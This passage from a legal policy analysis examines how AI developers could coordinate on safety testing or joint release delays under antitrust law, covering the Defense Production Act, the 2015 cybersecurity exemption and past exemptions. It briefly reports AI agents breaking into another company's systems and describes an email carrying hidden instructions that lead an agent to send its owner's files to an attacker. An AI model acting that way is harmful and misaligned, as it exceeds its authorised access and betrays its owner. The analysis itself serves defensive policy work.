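The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary no such approval power and might make approval harder. Federal officials, including the president, could limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders, unless another law expressly referred to the emergency provision. A plaintiff could argue that a Secretary who approved a joint delay because of such a risk had bypassed this restriction. If Congress wants to allow approved agreements, writing both the approval power and an express exemption into law would be safer than leaving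 developers to wait years for a court to infer an exemption.

### A regulator that only receives reports

Reporting to an agency gives developers no antitrust protection, even if their agreement serves the agency's goals. In *National Gerimedical Hospital v. Blue Cross* (1981), an insurer in Kansas City refused to accept a new hospital into its network because the hospital lacked approval from a local planning body. Congress had funded such bodies to discourage wasteful hospital building. The Supreme Court still refused immunity, because no regulator had required or approved the insurer's decision.

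Most of the FRONTIER Act works through reports, audits and recommendations. In the 90-day case, the developers could each send the Commerce Department their test results and a copy of their agreement. Even if officials read everything and raised no objection, the developers would have no more protection than the oil companies had.

The duty to follow a published safety framework differs from an order to withhold a model because each developer chooses the rules in its framework and can change them later. Suppose each of the three developers wrote a 90-day delay into its framework. Breaking that promise could cost up to $1 million a day. But if the three had agreed to adopt the same delay, a plaintiff would challenge that original agreement.

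Developers might get some of the assurance they want without any agreement. Each could decide alone to adopt a delay, read its rivals' published frameworks, and check the annual audits to see whether those rivals had followed them. As with separate letters to the White House, a rival could still change its mind. Under the bill, it would have up to 30 days after a significant change to its framework to publish its reasons, so the other developers might not find out until it had released the model.

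## Setting up a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act already lets officials approve an agreement between developers, which the FRONTIER Act would not. Congress passed it in 1950, soon after the Korean War began, to give the government more control over the industries it depended on. Section 708 (50 U.S.C. § 4558) lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among firms. Once officials approve the agreement, firms that follow it have a defense against antitrust suits. The firms can also adopt a plan of action, a document that explains how they will carry out the agreement.

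Writers on AI governance raised the idea of using Section 708 for safety agreements after President Biden relied on another part of the Act in his 2023 order on AI. This approach would not require new legislation. But the procedure is long, and past administrations have used it to increase the supply of a product, whereas a pacing agreement would keep a product off the market.

### Getting to the first meeting

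The president must first find that circumstances "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or its preparedness programs. The word "may" sets a fairly low bar, since no attack needs to have occurred. The president can then consult companies about an agreement or delegate the task to a Senate-confirmed official. This official, the sponsor, must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before talking to the companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to start.

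The sponsor also needs published rules on how companies will develop and carry out agreements. The public must have a chance to comment on the rules, which must normally be published at least 30 days before they take effect.

The defense covers work on a new agreement only if the president (or his delegate) initiated it. Developers can ask the government to start the process, as any group of competitors may, but they should draft the agreement in the official meetings rather than write it in private and then ask an official to sign it.

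The sponsor chairs those meetings, and the Attorney General and the FTC chair attend or send delegates. The sponsor announces each meeting at least seven days ahead in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Outsiders can submit written views, and they can attend unless the sponsor closes the meeting for a reason federal open-meetings law recognizes, such as protecting classified information or trade secrets. A meeting about how a model might help someone build a weapon would surely be closed. The sponsor must still send a word-for-word transcript to the Attorney General and the FTC, and anyone who thinks the government is wrongly withholding the transcript can sue in the federal court in Washington, D.C.

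The Act provides a faster procedure for agreements needed after "an event that degrades or destroys critical infrastructure." If the president personally decides that such an agreement is necessary, the sponsor can skip the ten-day consultation and publish the rules as soon as practicable. This might help after an AI-assisted attack had shut down a power grid, but it would not help developers who wanted to prevent such an attack.

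### Approval and supervision

Two officials must approve the finished agreement. The sponsor must certify in writing that the agreement is necessary and send a copy to Congress. The Attorney General must then consult the FTC chair, find that the agreement's purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" through a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement, and publish that finding in the Federal Register. Every plan of action needs the same approvals.

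Once the agreement is in place, a federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry it out, and the Attorney General and the FTC chair must monitor it, partly to protect competition. The companies keep records and let officials inspect them. The Energy Department's version of these rules, *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025), requires companies to keep the records for five years. The records include any messages the companies send each other, or anyone else in their industry, about carrying out the agreement.

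The participants must also be "reasonably representative" of their industry or the relevant part of it. In the 90-day case, the three developers might have to invite smaller companies to join.

An agreement expires after five years unless the sponsor and the Attorney General renew it, and either of them can end or change it sooner. Conduct after it expires or ends is not protected. Read literally, the statute also removes the defense after any change, even a minor one. A court would probably interpret this as removing protection only for conduct the new version no longer allows, but developers would be safer if they obtained a new finding from the Attorney General for each revision.

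### What the defense covers

A company that is sued or prosecuted can use the defense against claims under the federal antitrust laws "or any similar law of any State." Subscribers in Texas or New York therefore could not avoid the defense by suing under their own states' antitrust laws, as they might if only California had approved the agreement.

To use the defense, however, the company must prove that it complied with Section 708, the sponsor's rules, and the terms of the agreement. If it is accused over how it carried out the agreement, it must also prove that the conduct was specified in an approved agreement or plan or fell within its scope. The defense is available only if the president or his delegate authorized and "actively supervised" the agreement.

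Section 708 does not define active supervision. Congress added the current wording in 1991, eleven years after the wine case made active supervision a condition of state-action immunity, so a judge might well borrow the standard from the state-action cases. If so, a company in the 90-day case would want to show that an official had reviewed the delay of the particular model, because a general approval from three years earlier might not be enough.

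The plaintiff can still defeat the defense by showing that the company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws." This standard is better for defendants than the pre-1991 version, which protected only acts taken in good faith. But suppose an executive at one of the three developers wrote that a 90-day delay for its rivals would be a good chance to catch up. The message would not prove that the company joined the agreement for that reason, but it might persuade a judge to let a jury decide.

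The defense also depends on the developers following the rules day to day. If engineers from two of them met privately to decide how to handle a failed model, that would be a meeting to carry out the agreement, held without a federal employee present. The plaintiff could then argue that their companies had broken the rules and lost the defense.

Section 708 also gives some protection against contract claims. Suppose a developer had promised a hospital a new model by June and had to withhold it. The developer has a defense if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out an approved agreement "during an emergency," though it must still try to limit the hospital's losses. An ordinary 90-day delay might not count as action taken during an emergency.

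### Whether Section 708 expires

Most of the Defense Production Act expires on a set date unless Congress renews it. Congress had renewed it 53 times by 2023, according to Neenan and Nicastro's report for Congress, *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023). Section 708 is one of the few exceptions. The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* exempts it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) confirms this.

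The exclusion does not cover the section that defines "national defense." If the rest of the Act lapsed, the government could still sponsor agreements "to help provide for the national defense," but the definition would no longer be in force. A plaintiff could then argue for a narrower, more military meaning.

This could easily happen. In November 2025 Congress extended the Act only until January 30, 2026. Congress later extended it again, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the programs in a stopgap law that President Trump signed on September 3. That law funds the government until December 11, and the extension for defense production apparently ends the same day. Congress has sometimes repaired a lapse by backdating the renewal, as it did in 1991 after a gap of ten months, but developers could not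 count on this when signing an agreement.

### Medical supplies, nuclear fuel and munitions

In March 2020 President Trump delegated his Section 708 powers over the response to COVID-19 to the Secretaries of Health and Human Services and Homeland Security. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, put a voluntary agreement into effect on August 17. Under it, manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies could work with FEMA and each other to produce more of what hospitals lacked and send it where it was needed most. The agreement took effect almost five months after the delegation, even though FEMA already had general rules for such agreements and was responding to a pandemic. The first plan of action, for protective equipment such as masks, came later that year.

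The Energy Department had less in place when it started. In May 2025 an executive order directed it to seek voluntary agreements with American nuclear energy companies because the country depended on foreign enriched uranium. The department wrote its own rules and invited companies to join a consortium. The department's *Energy Department to Establish New Consortium for Nuclear Fuel Supply Chain* (2025) scheduled the first meeting for October. Its *DPA Consortium Voluntary Agreement Open for Public Comment* (2025) gave the public one week in November to comment on a draft.

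In practice, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division exercises the Attorney General's power to approve agreements. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2025) records that Gail Slater, then head of the division, made the required finding on December 12. The department's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026) records that her acting successor approved a revised agreement and three plans of action the following April.

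| Step | Date | Days after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department publishes its rule | August 25, 2025 | 0 |
| First consortium meeting (scheduled) | October 14, 2025 | 50 |
| Draft agreement opens for comment | November 17, 2025 | 84 |
| Finding on the agreement published | December 19, 2025 | 116 |
| Findings on the revised agreement and the plans of action published | April 23, 2026 | 241 |

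The plans cover the whole life of nuclear fuel. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes a committee on "material sufficiency," with subcommittees for mining and milling, conversion, and enrichment. A second committee covers the use of fuel, including its fabrication and recycling, and a third covers workers, supply chains and finance. The companies may consult each other on ways to keep American reactors supplied and carry them out.

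If the government published a similar rule for AI on January 4, 2027, and moved at the same speed, the first plans of action would be ready on September 2. According to the METR finding that Felstead cites, the length of the software tasks AI can complete would double about twice in that time. A dangerous-capability test developers proposed in January could be outdated before officials approved it. The nuclear companies also had a president who wanted the agreement to succeed.

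The Pentagon's effort began with a presidential memo of June 11, 2026, which proposed voluntary agreements to remove bottlenecks in munitions production. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act*, Michael Cadenazzi, an assistant secretary of defense, said the agreements would let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude." Ten to twelve companies wanted to build solid rocket motors, and he hoped to bring all the makers into one room to discuss how best to approach that market. Other meetings might cover shortages of materials and workers or the certification of new parts. Companies would still need an approved agreement before they could rely on the Act's antitrust defense to carry out anything they discussed.

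### Whether "national defense" covers AI risks

The Act's definition of national defense goes well beyond the military. The full definition, which Mehra (2025) quotes in *Executive Orders on AI*, includes energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration." Critical infrastructure means systems, "whether physical or cyber-based," so vital that losing them would debilitate national security, which includes the economy and public health.

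A model that can break into a power company's network fits this language well. Under the Act, homeland security also includes efforts to prevent terrorist attacks, so an agreement could cover models that might help terrorists make a biological weapon. The danger of an AI system causing harm on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July, fits less obviously, but emergency preparedness extends to accidents and human-caused disasters.

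Mehra makes the best case for a narrower reading. Biden's AI order used the Act to make developers report on their models, and Mehra argues that this went beyond a statute about producing and stockpiling tangible goods. The order also treated AI as a speculative future threat. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticizes presidents of both parties more generally for using "an ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidize favored industries. If the definition covers every possible harm from a new technology, it no longer limits how the Act can be used.

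But Mehra mainly criticizes compulsory reporting, and the criticism applies less strongly to a voluntary agreement. Mehra accepts that the government can use the Act to coordinate voluntary agreements among manufacturers to plan for future crises, and thinks that the ordinary meaning of national security has probably come to include cybersecurity. An agreement about models that can attack infrastructure would therefore probably satisfy the definition, but one to slow AI down because of its effects on jobs probably would not.

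The harder problem may be getting President Trump or his delegate to make the required finding of a possible direct threat to national defense. The president could do so and still consider the fear of extinction a "hoax," since the finding could be limited to cyberattacks.

### Whether a production statute can support a pause

Joint testing does not reduce anyone's output, but the 90-day case does. In that case, developers would have to persuade a court that the Defense Production Act allows them to withhold a product, despite the word "production" in its name.

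Their best argument comes from the text of Section 708, which used to allow agreements that would help defend the country through "preparedness programs and the expansion of productive capacity and supply." In 2009, Congress replaced this with "to help provide for the national defense." Developers could argue that a judge should not restore a limit that Congress removed. They could add that the Attorney General's test would make little sense if approved agreements never harmed competition. Protecting infrastructure also sometimes means keeping a dangerous tool away from attackers until the infrastructure's defenders are ready.

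A plaintiff would reply that the section's heading still refers to the "expansion of production capacity and supply." The Energy Department used similar language in its 2025 rule, sixteen years after Congress removed it from the operative text. The Act's declaration of policy directs agencies to ensure that the country has enough productive capacity, and the pandemic, nuclear and munitions efforts were all meant to increase supply. A judge who follows the rule that antitrust exemptions must be read narrowly might hesitate to approve an agreement that restricts supply. The plaintiff could add that a joint delay might keep the newest models from the military.

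The developers have the better textual argument, because a heading usually cannot override the text below it. However, no court appears to have decided whether Section 708 can support a joint limit on output, so the first company to sign would risk a ruling that it cannot.

The developers could improve their chances by giving the delay a productive purpose. For example, the agreement could require them to use the 90 days to let power companies and hospitals scan their systems with the withheld model and repair the weaknesses it found. The agreement would then increase the supply of something the country needs for its defense, and the developers could explain why the model had to stay off the market.

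### Choosing a sponsor

Many departments could sponsor an AI agreement. According to Neenan and Nicastro, a 2012 executive order gave this power to the head of every agency that holds other powers under the order. These agencies include the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, and Homeland Security.

The Department of Homeland Security has experience from the pandemic and is responsible for protecting infrastructure. The Defense Department could most easily explain the connection to national defense, but it is also a customer that may want new models quickly. The Energy Department's existing rule applies only to agreements with nuclear energy companies.

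The Commerce Department is probably the best choice because it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models. The center's staff could help provide the active supervision that the antitrust defense requires. The Secretary of Commerce, with help from the other departments, would still have to explain how the agreement serves national defense.

The president could remove any doubt about the Secretary's authority with a new order. He did something similar for energy in September, when he let both the Interior and Energy Departments use certain powers under the Act, as *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reports.

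### Two draft agreements

In outline, an agreement on joint testing and one for the 90-day case might look like this:

| Term | Joint threat testing | The 90-day case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether models could help attack critical infrastructure | Give operators of infrastructure time to prepare before a dangerous model is released |
| Permitted conduct | Choose shared tests, run them on each other's models and exchange findings about dangers | Withhold for up to 90 days any model that fails an approved test |
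| Forbidden subjects | Prices, customers, launch dates and training plans | The same, apart from notice that a model has failed and will be withheld |
| The Secretary's role | Approve each test and send staff to every meeting | Also confirm each failure, set the length of the delay and end it early if the danger is fixed |
| Leaving | Written notice at any time | Written notice at any time |

The testing agreement has a good chance of approval. The Attorney General would ask why each company could not send its models to the federal testing center instead. The developers could answer that attacks that worked on one company's model often help in designing tests for another's, and that their own engineers know these attacks best. Each developer would still decide separately what to do with the results, so the agreement would do little harm to competition.

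The testing agreement makes the 90-day agreement harder to justify. Once the government has approved joint tests, the Attorney General can ask why each developer should not decide for itself whether to release a model that failed, which would be less anticompetitive than a joint delay. The developers would need evidence that individual decisions would not be enough, such as a record of companies releasing models early because they expected a rival to do so. The July statement, in which the leading developers acknowledged pressure not to slow down alone, would help, but the Attorney General might want more than a statement from companies that would benefit from the agreement.

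Withholding a model also requires closer supervision than joint testing, for which a federal employee who attends meetings and reads test reports may be enough. Before developers withhold a model, the Secretary should decide whether it really failed and how long the delay should last. If that decision took two months, the developers would have to either release the model in the meantime or withhold it without clear protection.

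The right to leave also brings back the weakness of separate letters to the White House, because a rival with a similar failed model could give notice halfway through a delay and release its model immediately. The agreement could require 30 days' notice, but stronger penalties for leaving would make it less voluntary.

One option is to seek approval for joint testing first and for the delay later. The sponsor could submit the testing agreement with a plan of action for the tests, then propose a revised agreement if the tests found a serious danger that companies were not handling well on their own. The revision would need its own finding from the Attorney General. In the nuclear case, the finding on the revised agreement appeared 125 days after the first finding, so the developers should not wait for a model to fail before asking.

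### When sponsorship becomes pressure

A developer may find it hard to refuse an invitation from an official who has power over it in other ways. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. It also lets him demand information from companies, and he has delegated this power to the Secretary of Commerce. If the Secretary also sponsored the agreement, a company that declined to join might worry that the Secretary would then demand its records.

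The sponsor could also use the agreement to obtain things that Congress has not required. Officials might start with a test for cyberattacks and later press the developers to share commercial plans or change what their models refuse to do for the government. Because the companies had nominally agreed, officials could avoid asking Congress for a law that a developer could challenge in court. A small company might face even more pressure if officials treated joining as proof that its models were safe enough to buy.

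The Energy Department's rule lets any company leave its agreement by writing to the Secretary. Section 708 does not state this right explicitly, so the rule for AI should. It should also say that an amendment binds a company only once the company accepts it, and that refusing to join will not count against a developer when it bids for government work. Officials are also less likely to threaten a company in a meeting if the Justice Department and the FTC will receive the transcript, though the transcript would not reveal a threat made by telephone beforehand.

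A company that leaves the agreement should decide on its own when to release its models. If it keeps withholding a model because of a private understanding with the developers that stayed, the defense no longer covers that conduct.

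## Adapting the cybersecurity information-sharing exemption

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the "2015 Act") exempts competitors from antitrust law when they warn each other about hackers and help each other stop them. Companies can use this exemption immediately, without government approval. Under the Defense Production Act, developers have to wait for officials to approve their agreement, which took months in the nuclear case. AI developers can already rely on the 2015 Act for some safety work, and the Schiff–Banks bill is modeled on it. But the 2015 Act does not protect agreements to hold back a product, and it expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it.

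### What the 2015 Act exempts

The exemption, a subsection of the U.S. Code, applies when private entities exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure," or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. A private entity can be a company, a nonprofit or an individual, so a startup or an independent testing laboratory can take part alongside the largest developers. Foreign governments and the companies they control cannot. Participants do not have to register or notify an agency. The exemption also covers state antitrust law, as a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance explains.

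A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat. Examples in the statute include a weakness in a computer system, a method of defeating its security controls, and the harm an incident caused, including a description of what the attackers took. A defensive measure is something a company applies to a computer system to detect, prevent or mitigate a threat, such as a software patch. The definition in Title 6 of the U.S. Code excludes measures that destroy or substantially harm someone else's system without consent. Developers therefore could not use the exemption to share a program that wipes stolen files from a thief's server.

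Both terms depend on the definition of a cybersecurity threat, which is roughly an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. An action that only breaks a consumer terms-of-service agreement does not count. The definition protects computers and data, so it does not cover a recipe for a nerve agent, which may be far more dangerous than a stolen password but does not give access to a computer system.

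The companies must also act for a "cybersecurity purpose," which means protecting a system or its information from a threat or vulnerability. The statute does not require this to be their only purpose, so a developer that warned a rival about an attack partly to improve its own reputation would probably still qualify. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. For an AI developer, this could mean deleting a user's name from a chat log.

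The 2015 Act does not permit competitors to fix prices, divide markets, monopolize or organize boycotts, even if they have a good security reason. They also may not exchange prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning."

### Protection from other lawsuits

A separate section of the 2015 Act protects companies from claims outside antitrust law. Suppose a developer gives a competitor part of a chat log that shows an attack, and the user sues for breach of privacy. The antitrust exemption would not help, but this liability protection requires the court to dismiss the suit promptly if the developer followed the Act's rules.

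To qualify for the liability protection, a company that shares information with the federal government must generally use a process run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The antitrust exemption has no such condition. If the developer emailed the log to another agency, it might lose its defense to a privacy suit over that email, but it would still have the antitrust exemption for what it told its rival.

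In another respect, the antitrust exemption is broader than the liability protection, which covers monitoring a network and sharing information but not other kinds of help. An engineer could spend a week at a competitor's office repairing its systems after an attack without creating an antitrust problem. But if she accidentally deleted data there, the liability protection would not stop the competitor from suing.

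### The 2014 guidance and its possible update

Twenty months before Congress passed the 2015 Act, the two federal antitrust agencies had tried to solve the same problem without legislation. Some companies were not sharing information about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. In their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission wrote that they did not consider antitrust law a roadblock to legitimate sharing. They would apply the rule of reason and look at why the companies were sharing, what they shared and whether it was likely to harm competition. Sharing a string of data that identifies a virus, for example, is very different from sharing a business plan.

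The agencies had reviewed only one such arrangement. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit, planned a program in which energy companies would exchange best practices and information about vulnerabilities, and perhaps later about attacks in progress. The Justice Department said it did not intend to sue, partly because the institute banned discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation. AI developers would find it hard to avoid discussing future product innovation, because warning others about what an unreleased model can do would mean discussing it.

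Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that Congress still had to act in 2015 because guidance could not stop a customer or a state from suing. The exemption may have legalized little additional conduct, but it gave companies far more certainty about what the law allowed.

An update for AI, which the Justice Department said in September it was considering, would have the same weakness, but it could still be useful. According to Mondaq, courts may find agency guidance persuasive in private and state cases. Much of the 2014 statement's reasoning comes from general collaboration guidelines that the agencies withdrew in 2024, so an update could also give it a firmer basis. It could confirm that developers may exchange jailbreaks and incident reports, though Mondaq doubts that the 2014 approach settles anything about pace or release dates.

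### The Year 2000 exemption

In 1998, Congress passed a temporary exemption for another computer problem. Many programs were going to read dates in 2000 as dates in 1900, which could have disabled banks, utilities and defense systems. That summer, the Justice Department reviewed two plans for exchanging information about repairs, but Congress found that fear of lawsuits was still discouraging companies from sharing information. The *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) exempted conduct "solely for the purpose of and limited to" correcting or avoiding these failures, or sharing information to help do so.

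This exemption was broader than the later one in that it expressly covered "making and implementing an agreement," so rivals could, for example, agree on a joint schedule for repairing their systems. But the word "solely" made it riskier for a company with mixed motives. Congress also told courts to read the exemption narrowly, and excluded any agreement to boycott someone, allocate a market or fix prices or output. If Congress copied this text for AI, developers could agree on how to repair a dangerous flaw, but the 90-day case would probably be excluded as an agreement to fix output.

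The Y2K exemption ended in July 2001, about eighteen months after January 1, 2000. A temporary exemption suited the Y2K problem because everyone knew when it would arrive and that it would then pass. AI developers, by contrast, cannot name a date after which they will no longer need to warn each other about dangerous models.

### Which AI information the 2015 Act covers

The same kind of AI information can fall on either side of the line, depending on its content:

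| Information | Covered | Doubtful | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model weights | How the thieves got in and what they took | | The weights themselves |
| Jailbreak method | One that makes an AI agent hand over private files | One that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a poison | |
| Dangerous-capability test result | A flaw the model found in real software | A score for hacking ability | A score for help with biological weapons |
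| Incident report | A break-in by AI agents | | Harmful medical advice from a chatbot |
| Planned release date | | | The date of a new model |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Hackers who copy weights from a developer's servers harm the confidentiality of information on a computer system. The developer can tell its rivals how the hackers got in, and the rivals can help investigate. The developer doesn't need to give them the weights, because a description of the stolen files is enough to identify the threat.

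A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email, and an AI agent that reads the email sends the attacker its owner's files. The jailbreak has defeated a security control, so developers can share the method. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison is harder to classify, because the refusal was meant to protect the public and the computer still works normally. A developer could argue that making a model do what its owner has forbidden harms the system's integrity. A plaintiff would reply that the user had only broken the terms of service.

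Test results often contain several kinds of information, and the 2015 Act does not cover all of them. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a hospital's software, developers may discuss it because it is a vulnerability. A score showing that the model can break into 40% of test networks describes what the model could do, not an attack or a particular weakness. Developers might argue that the score helps others prepare for an attack, but rivals would also learn from it how capable an unreleased product is. A score on a biological weapons test falls outside the Act, however serious the threat, because the threat is to people rather than computer systems.

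Whether the exemption covers an incident report depends on the type of incident. The definition of a threat does not require a human attacker, so OpenAI could have told other developers how its agents broke into Hugging Face. The exemption would not cover a report that a chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice, because no one attacked a computer system. Developers could still share that report if doing so satisfied the rule of reason.

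A planned release date is the easiest case to exclude. Even if a company calls it safety information, it describes future competitive plans, not a threat. Sharing the date of a security patch is easier to justify, since other companies may need it to protect their systems. An incident report that contains both dates should go to rivals without the release date.

Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, is another doubtful case. American developers have accused Chinese companies of using deceptive accounts to do this on a large scale. The developers could describe it as an unauthorized effort to extract information from their systems. But the accounts receive the kind of answers that any customer can get, so a court might see only a breach of contract. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google,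 testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. The 2015 Act covers ordinary hacking of AI companies, so a Just Security article goes too far in concluding that the Act does not cover current AI risks. Its writers gave input on the Schiff–Banks bill, so they had a reason to stress the gaps. Still, the testimony suggests that developers do not rely on the Act in doubtful cases.

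In the 90-day case, the developers could warn each other about software flaws that a failed model had found. They might also argue that the exemption covers the delay itself, but a court that reads exemptions narrowly would probably reject this. The exemption applies only to exchanging information and giving assistance, and a developer that agrees to stop selling its own product is not obviously assisting anyone in the ordinary sense. In the developers' favor, withholding a model that can hack power companies does help prevent cyberattacks, and the 2015 Act, unlike the 1998 exemption, does not name limits on output among the conduct it forbids.

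### Whether companies shared more

It is hard to tell whether the 2015 Act made companies share more. The best public numbers come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, created in 2016. Companies and government agencies send in technical information about threats, and the system passes it on to other participants. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures:

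| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,732,389 | 188 |
| 2018 | 4,407,831 | 252 |
| 2019 | 4,584,463 | 268 |
| 2020 | 12,041,366 | 304 |
| 2021 | 9,888,099 | 150 |
| 2022 | 809,844 | 135 |
| 2023 | 1,052,596 | 88 |
| 2024 | 10,281,582 | 105 |

Companies had the same exemption throughout these years, so it cannot explain the changes in sharing. Sharing fell sharply in 2022 because one federal participant, which had supplied about 9 million indicators, stopped contributing. It recovered in 2024 mainly because one cybersecurity company joined in March. That company supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. Without its indicators, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

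The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. According to The Record, the inspector general blamed an earlier part of this decline partly on the agency's failure to recruit and keep companies that would contribute information. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the agency had made limited progress in improving the quality of information in 2019 and 2020, even while participation was still growing. Information about a single new jailbreak could be more useful to an AI developer than a million addresses of suspicious computers.

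These government figures also omit the sharing that matters most for antitrust law. A company that calls a competitor about an attack uses the exemption but is not counted. There is no comparable figure from before the 2015 Act, and the Justice Department and the FTC wrote in 2014 that much sharing was already taking place.

Companies' lawyers are more confident that the law helped. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits it with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked American telephone networks. But the law's six-week lapse in the autumn of 2025 seems to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Companies may have needed the exemption less than they claimed, or may have expected Congress to restore it soon.

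Developers might also share less than an AI exemption allows. A developer may keep quiet about a flaw because it is embarrassing, or because a rival with the same flaw will lose customers.

### Lapses and short extensions

The 2015 Act's original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and the Act lapsed the next day as the federal government shut down. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) reports that the law reopening the government on November 12 restored the Act until January 30, 2026. It then lapsed again for a few days. On February 3, President Trump signed an extension to September 30, 2026, that changed only the expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026).

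The stopgap funding law that the president signed in September set the exemption's current expiry date, so the date depends on a budget deadline unrelated to cybersecurity. MeriTalk's *Senate Funding Plan Extends TMF, Cyber Authorities Into December* reports that the House had proposed funding the government until December 4 and the Senate chose December 11.

Congress has struggled to agree on a longer renewal despite support from both parties. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, as the main obstacle. He wants the renewal to address concerns about free speech.

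The House passed its annual defense bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 to 212 on July 22, according to Riley in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. Section 1706 of the bill would extend the 2015 Act by ten years, through 2035, and add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the section would also update the government's information-sharing procedures and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. None of these changes would let developers exchange release dates or jointly delay a model.

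The Senate had not begun debating its own defense bill by early November. A July vote to begin debate had failed 50 to 46. Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to military action involving Iran. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on November 1 to keep Section 1706 in the final version.

If the 2015 Act lapses, its sunset provision still protects information that companies exchanged before the expiry date. A warning sent on December 10 would remain exempt, but the same warning sent on December 14 might not be if Congress had let the Act expire.

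Congress backdated the February extension to the original expiry, according to Wiley Rein. But an engineer who discovers an attack while the exemption has lapsed must decide that day whether to call a rival, without knowing whether Congress will backdate the renewal. If it does not, a customer could sue over that call long after the exemption returns, because private plaintiffs generally have four years to bring an antitrust suit. The rule of reason and the 2014 statement would probably be enough to protect an ordinary warning about a virus. A cautious lawyer would be more likely to stop an engineer from sharing a jailbreak whose legal status was unclear even before the lapse.

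Short extensions cause more trouble for projects that take time to build. The latest extension added only 72 days, less than the delay in the 90-day case. Three developers that wanted a shared system for reporting jailbreaks would have to hire staff, agree on a format and connect their networks, and the exemption might expire before they finished. Industry groups told Congress in July that GOLD EAGLE, the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, also depends on the 2015 Act.

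The developers could write a contract that suspends the system whenever the exemption lapses. This would limit their legal risk, but the warnings would stop on a date that hackers could look up in advance.

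## Learning from past exemptions and supervised cooperation

The 2015 Act lets rivals exchange warnings, but the government has sometimes let them go much further and jointly limit what they make or sell. Past programs show how companies use permission to cooperate and whether they stop when it ends. For contrast, the last row of the table below covers carmakers that cooperated on pollution controls without an exemption.

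| Program | What rivals could do together | Who supervised | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry codes, 1933–35 | Write rules for their industry, including prices and production limits | A new federal agency | The Supreme Court struck it down |
| Wartime certificates, 1942–47 | Anything the War Production Board certified as necessary for the war | The board, after consulting the Attorney General | Congress repealed the law |
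| Oil agreement, under a 1975 law | Share information and supplies in an international emergency | The Energy and Justice Departments and the FTC | It outlasted the crisis, and Congress updated the law in 1998 |
| Television guidelines, 1990–93 | Write voluntary guidelines on violence | Nobody | It expired after three years |
| Medical countermeasures, under a 2006 law | Discuss drugs and vaccines, then seek approval for agreements | The health secretary, the Attorney General and the FTC | Congress kept it, with changes in 2013 and 2019 |
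| Carmakers' pollution work, 1950s and 1960s | Nothing beyond what antitrust law already allowed | Nobody | The Justice Department sued |

### Industry codes in the Depression

Congress hoped to stop the fall in prices and wages with the National Industrial Recovery Act, which exempted companies from antitrust law if they followed approved codes. Trade associations drafted the codes for their industries, and a new agency, the National Recovery Administration (NRA), approved them. According to *Report on Antitrust Implications of Joint Industry Activities under Price Controls* (Sadd, Huth et al., 1975), the codes limited production, set prices and made companies disclose their costs and output. A company that broke its industry's code committed a misdemeanor, even if it had never wanted a code.

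Antitrust prosecutors did little to check companies' conduct under the codes. According to *Robert H. Jackson at the Antitrust Division*, Jackson, who later ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, recalled "a pretty general suspension of antitrust law activity" in those years.

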